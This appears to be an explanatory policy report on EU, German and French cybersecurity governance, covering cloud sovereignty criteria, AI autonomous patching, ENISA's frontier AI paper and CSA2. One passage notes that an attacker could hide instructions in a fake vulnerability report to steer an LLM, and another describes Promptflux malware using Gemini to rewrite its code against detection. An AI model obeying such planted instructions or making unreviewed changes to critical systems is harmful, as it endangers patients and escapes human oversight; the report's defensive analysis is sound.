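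The Commission presented CADA on 3 June 2026. *Making CADA Deliver* (2026), from the cybersecurity industry association Eurosmart, describes CADA's cloud sovereignty framework as a complement to the EUCS. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) welcomes the definitions at the framework's level 3 and above, but warns that providers could use subcontractors to get around them. CISPE represents European cloud providers, who stand to gain from strict rules. Separating sovereignty from technical security may help the EU finish the technical scheme, but governments still have to agree on when to exclude a provider.

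### BSI's own sovereignty criteria

BSI has moved beyond disclosure. In spring 2026 it published *Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy* (C3A), which adds sovereignty criteria to C5. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* gives examples. A provider must be able to disconnect from its non-European partner without harming the service, and must test this at least once a year. One criterion requires all staff with access to the provider's systems to be EU citizens living in the EU, and a stricter version requires them to live in Germany.

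C3A is not binding, though authorities can write it into laws or tenders. CISPE objects that C3A allows American-owned subcontractors with a main branch in the EU, and that it requires providers to analyse the risk of foreign access every year but not to reduce it. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that BSI's Luise Kranich replied that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that the aim is to make dependencies controllable.

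CISPE has a point about the risk analysis, since writing down a legal risk does not stop a foreign court. But France has not eliminated American technology either. S3NS, a cloud provider set up by the French company Thales and operated with Google, obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Bômont argues that such arrangements give real technical protection but cannot fully remove the risk of outside interference.

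ANSSI and BSI are trying to bring their criteria closer together. In a joint statement on 17 November 2025, described by ANSSI (2025), they committed to robust European standards for the cloud. heise online's *German-French Digital Summit* reports that they want compatible criteria and methods for checking them, but only "where possible". Their predecessors had announced a joint secure-cloud label nine years earlier.

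France and Germany then published the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) on 17 June. They asked the Commission to define the highest protection standards for the most sensitive data, including safeguards against non-EU law. However, the paper is not legally binding, and it allows for providers headquartered in trusted partner countries under certain conditions. The two governments agree more on the aim than on which companies should qualify, and a SecNumCloud qualification is still not interchangeable with a C5 report.

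### Can an AI system patch a network by itself?

ANSSI's R9 forbids AI to reconfigure network equipment or deploy virtual machines automatically, among other actions. In July 2026, ENISA wrote that providers of critical services "may be forced to use autonomous patching" because organisational approval is too slow. A hospital that read both could reasonably wonder whether it may let AI patch its systems.

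ENISA is concerned about speed. It cites industry research in which attackers exploited new vulnerabilities within 15 minutes of disclosure. Many organisations send each change to a committee that may take days to approve it. The number of flaws is also rising. One company told ENISA that its count of catalogued vulnerabilities rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 a year later, and then to about 500 a day when it used frontier AI tools.

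The two positions conflict less than they seem to. ENISA was predicting what providers may have to do, and it warned that automatic updates could break systems and that AI-written patches could introduce bugs. ANSSI's R9 applies to generative AI systems, so it does not cover ordinary software that installs a supplier's signed update. ANSSI also accepts that AI can help automate some security functions.

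ENISA's request for human-gated workflows helps only partly. ENISA wants people involved in incident response and triage (sorting problems by urgency), but does not call for a person to approve every patch. It also wants defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, but does not explain how careful human review would fit into that time.

One solution is for people to approve certain actions in advance. The hospital could let ordinary update software install signed patches on its public website immediately and restore the old version if the site fails. An LLM could help sort incoming warnings, but under R27 it should not act freely on them, because an attacker could hide instructions in a fake vulnerability report. A person would still approve any change to the systems that control ventilators.

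The guidance still conflicts when an LLM writes a patch and installs it on a critical system before anyone has checked it. R9 rules this out, while ENISA expects that some providers may not have time for a check. Disconnecting the affected machine could give a person time to check the patch, but in a hospital this might interrupt care.

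## Who does which part of the work, and who decides?

ENISA, BSI and ANSSI prepare much of their advice on AI together, but other bodies make most of the binding decisions about it. The Commission supervises the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. National market authorities supervise most AI systems, with BSI and ANSSI mainly in a supporting role. The Commission wants to give ENISA more operational work, and the member states are still negotiating how much.

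### How the agencies use each other's work

ANSSI's 2024 guide refers readers to ENISA, BSI and other bodies for subjects it doesn't cover. BSI has said that AIC4 should feed into European certification, and it based the newest C5 largely on ENISA's draft cloud scheme. Reusing each other's work saves effort, but a national catalogue can feed into a European scheme only once the EU has finished one.

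BSI and ANSSI also work together in the G7, which developed its bill of materials for AI under the Canadian and then the French presidency, according to ANSSI's *G7*. The declaration of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) records that France, led by ANSSI, hosted the group's plenary in Paris on 27 May.

### How ENISA wrote its frontier AI paper

The version history in ENISA's July 2026 paper on frontier AI shows who reviewed the text and when. ENISA finished an internal draft on 4 May. On 8 May it shared a new version with two networks that it supports: the CSIRTs Network, which links national incident-response teams, and EU-CyCLONe, which links national crisis managers. ENISA had added comments from both by 29 May and more from EU-CyCLONe by 11 June. The Management Board gave feedback in mid-June, and only minor edits followed.

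BSI and ANSSI take part in both networks, and Germany and France have seats on the Board, so they had several chances to object before publication. The history does not show who asked for which change. The paper quotes the Dutch, Irish and Belgian cybersecurity authorities but neither BSI nor ANSSI. This is weak evidence of how much BSI and ANSSI influenced the text, because the quotations come from the quoted authorities' own statements.

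ENISA gives separate recommendations for the EU, national authorities and defenders. For the EU, it suggests common benchmarks for evaluating the security of advanced models, including simulations of chained attacks, in which an attacker combines several small flaws. It also suggests using incident reports, malware samples and similar data to train European defensive AI, under strong safeguards. Companies may resist this. In its *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026), the European employers' confederation BusinessEurope supports having companies report each incident only once but opposes a central EU repository of incident data.

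ENISA's most expensive recommendations are for national authorities. It wants them to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses, use AI to hunt for intruders, learn to evaluate products that contain AI, and make critical operators attest to a zero-trust baseline in annual audits. ENISA cannot order any of this. It also warns that national teams could receive more incident reports than they can handle, because more organisations must now report and AI speeds up attacks. ENISA raises the question of how authorities should choose between incidents that all meet the legal threshold, but proposes only that governments agree on priorities and arrange extra capacity in advance.

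ENISA advises defenders to assume that an intruder may already be inside their systems and to look continuously for combinations of weaknesses. It also advises them to use AI to sort alerts, with human review, so that they can meet 24-hour notification deadlines. It accepts that small companies may need help, including access to the latest AI models.

### What BSI and ANSSI said about frontier AI

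BSI commented early on Claude Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities, which the American company Anthropic presented in April 2026. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said her office had not yet been able to test the model but had learned how it works in personal discussions with the developers, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports that BSI expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities.

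The Commission was also talking to Anthropic. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that on 28 April the Commission's spokesman confirmed it still had no access to Project Glasswing, in which companies use Mythos's findings to patch their software. The article adds that neither ANSSI nor ENISA had published an official position on Mythos by 29 May. ENISA's draft was by then in its third version.

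ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, sounded calmer than BSI when he spoke to French deputies on 13 May. He said AI accelerates existing trends rather than breaking with them completely, though he expected significantly more incidents in the coming years. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026) also records his warning about a "monoculture". If organisations rush to deploy the same few models, a single weakness could affect all of them at once.

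Strubel called it illusory to try to fix every flaw instantly. He wants systems that can tolerate an unpatched flaw for a while. One deputy at the hearing cited an ANSSI figure that attackers first used 29% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 on or before the day they were published. This supports Strubel's view, because even an organisation that patched within minutes would have been too late for some of them.

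CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident-response team, was similarly measured about attackers' tools. It described Promptflux, malware designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code every hour to avoid detection, but noted that such programs seem to come from fairly skilled developers.

### What the Commission has asked ENISA to do

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, presented on 7 July 2026, gives ENISA a role in most of its actions for that year.

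| Task | Responsible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | ENISA, with other EU bodies | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better tools and practices for handling vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Blueprint for access to advanced AI | Commission, in coordination with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
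| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign for critical open-source software | ENISA, with the Commission, member states and others | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Grand Challenge on repairing vulnerabilities with AI | Commission, in cooperation with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The access blueprint responds to the kind of problem Mythos exposed. Some developers limit their strongest models to selected organisations, and the European Commission complains that they often do not explain how they choose. The blueprint would set out criteria for access by hospitals, authorities, security companies and others, and what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. But as guidance it would create no new obligations, so a developer could still refuse access.

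The open-source campaign would match projects with sponsors. A rail operator that depends on a small software library could lend its maintainers an engineer or pay for AI tools. Maintainers need this help. ENISA reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their vulnerability disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the reports. ENISA says the quality of AI-generated reports has since improved a lot, which leaves maintainers with more real flaws to fix.

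Few results of the plan are visible so far. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November 2026, still describes the blueprint and the testing platform as future work. Neither is late, since the fourth-quarter deadline runs until the end of December. ENISA's July paper can count as early guidance, and in it ENISA promises to align its recommendations with the plan. ENISA also had a new report out in November on how AI is changing attack and defence, covered in Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026).

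### Testing AI for defenders and supervising AI models

On the testing platform, a hospital group, for example, could find out whether an AI model can detect flaws in a simulated copy of the group's network and suggest repairs that work. This testing is separate from the evaluation of AI models under the AI Act. Participants would bring their own access to the model, pay their own costs and be responsible for their own methods. ENISA would govern access to the platform, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre, and combine the results.

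An evaluation under the AI Act instead tests whether the model could help criminals attack hospitals, and whether the provider's safeguards would stop them. The Commission's AI Office supervises these evaluations for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access to the model or better safeguards, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

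The European Commission plans to support a separate European evaluation capacity in 2027. Most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. The new capacity would test models and safeguards, and its findings would inform the AI Office, but it would not certify providers' compliance with the Act. The plan does not give the evaluation work to ENISA, although ENISA had called for EU-wide benchmarks. A good result on ENISA's platform would therefore not show that a model meets the Act.

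### Who supervises AI systems in Germany and France?

The AI Act leaves most supervision of AI systems, such as recruitment tools or software that controls a power grid, to authorities that each member state chooses. The German bill that the cabinet approved in February 2026 gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy. The financial regulator, BaFin, covers much of the financial sector, and BSI contributes cybersecurity expertise.

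France chose a less centralised model. The scheme its government presented in September 2025 divides supervision among several bodies, including the data protection authority CNIL. The consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF) coordinates them, and ANSSI provides technical support. The scheme needed parliament's approval.

In April 2026 the French Prime Minister also announced a national authority for digital technology and AI, whose job is to manage the state's own IT. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that ANSSI would continue to set the state's cybersecurity requirements and check that ministries apply them.

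A company with a high-risk AI system could therefore deal with two sets of officials. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency might ask whether the system resists poisoned data, while BSI checks the company's general security under NIS2. The Act's cybersecurity duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include AI in critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 under the deal described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

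### What a standard or certificate is worth

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the reference of a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

Article 42 creates a similar presumption for a certificate issued under an EU cybersecurity scheme, if the scheme's reference is in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the Act's cybersecurity requirements, and only as far as the certificate covers them. If a recruitment tool had a certificate for its access controls and its protection against tampering, the provider would still have to prove separately that the tool is accurate and that people can oversee it. If the scheme did not deal with poisoned training data, the provider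 would also have to show how it handles that. An authority could overturn the presumption with evidence that the system is insecure.

Like an AIC4 report, a SecNumCloud qualification or a C5 report creates no such presumption.

The Commission wants to give certificates more legal effect. Global Relay, a compliance technology company, notes that Article 78 of the CSA2 proposal would give certified businesses a presumption of conformity with relevant cybersecurity obligations. Under Article 71, an organisation could have its own security certified, as well as its products and services.

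### What CSA2 would add to ENISA

CSA2, which the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026, would involve ENISA more in day-to-day operations. The agency would issue early alerts, build one or more stores of threat intelligence and provide vulnerability management services. It would also set up a helpdesk for victims of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment to unlock them. New certification schemes should normally take 12 months to develop. ENISA's budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025 according to the European Parliament.

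The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), which covers talks between national governments up to 22 May, describes broad support for the aims but many open questions about ENISA's operational tasks, fees and voting rules. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that the European Parliament provisionally plans a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text.

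France supports more European action but wants to keep sovereign powers national, as Strubel said in May about the revision of the Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). When ministers debated CSA2 on 9 June, France asked for proportionate protection of supply chains and a joint assessment of technical and non-technical risks, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Germany's view of ENISA's new tasks is less clear, and the article mentions no German contribution to the debate.

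The Czech Senate wants ENISA to keep a mainly supporting and coordinating role and warns against parallel communication. If a serious flaw were found in a common mail server, a company with offices in Berlin and Paris could receive alerts from BSI, CERT-FR and ENISA with different advice on what to do first. Supporters of a larger role for ENISA can answer that many countries have no agency as large as BSI, and that a common alert would help them most. Strubel said some overlap between French services for victims is acceptable if it ensures that nobody is left without help. Overlap works less well for alerts, because contradictory instructions during an attack delay the response. ENISA could reduce this risk by agreeing on the advice with the CSIRTs Network first, though this would also delay its alerts.

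The Commission proposes that each member state send two experts to ENISA, for a total of 54, compared with 12 at the end of 2025. Several governments questioned the cost, and the national agencies are already stretched. ANSSI can carry out about 50 security audits a year, while France has around 300 operators of vital importance, and NIS2 will bring some 20,000 organisations there under supervision. Sending two experts would be a serious loss for a country with a few dozen specialists, though a small one for ANSSI.

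The reply is that 27 countries would otherwise each have to build some of the same services. BusinessEurope calls a well-resourced ENISA vital because member states and businesses need stable expertise and help in building their own capacity. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls for the agency to become a trusted coordination hub. But the larger budget would start in 2028, at least a year after most of ENISA's deadlines under the Action Plan.

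Hungary, Finland and Estonia insisted in June that ENISA should above all support the member states, because security is a national responsibility. Portugal wanted national certification authorities to have more say in drawing up and maintaining EU schemes. Sweden argued for common rules, at least on supply chains, saying that the EU's more voluntary approach to risky suppliers of 5G networks had led to fragmentation.

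Several governments have also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU's power over the single market is a suitable legal basis for CSA2. In 2006, the Court of Justice accepted that basis for ENISA's role as an expert body. But CSA2 would also let the EU identify high-risk foreign suppliers and require mobile networks to rely less on them, which is much closer to what governments regard as national security.
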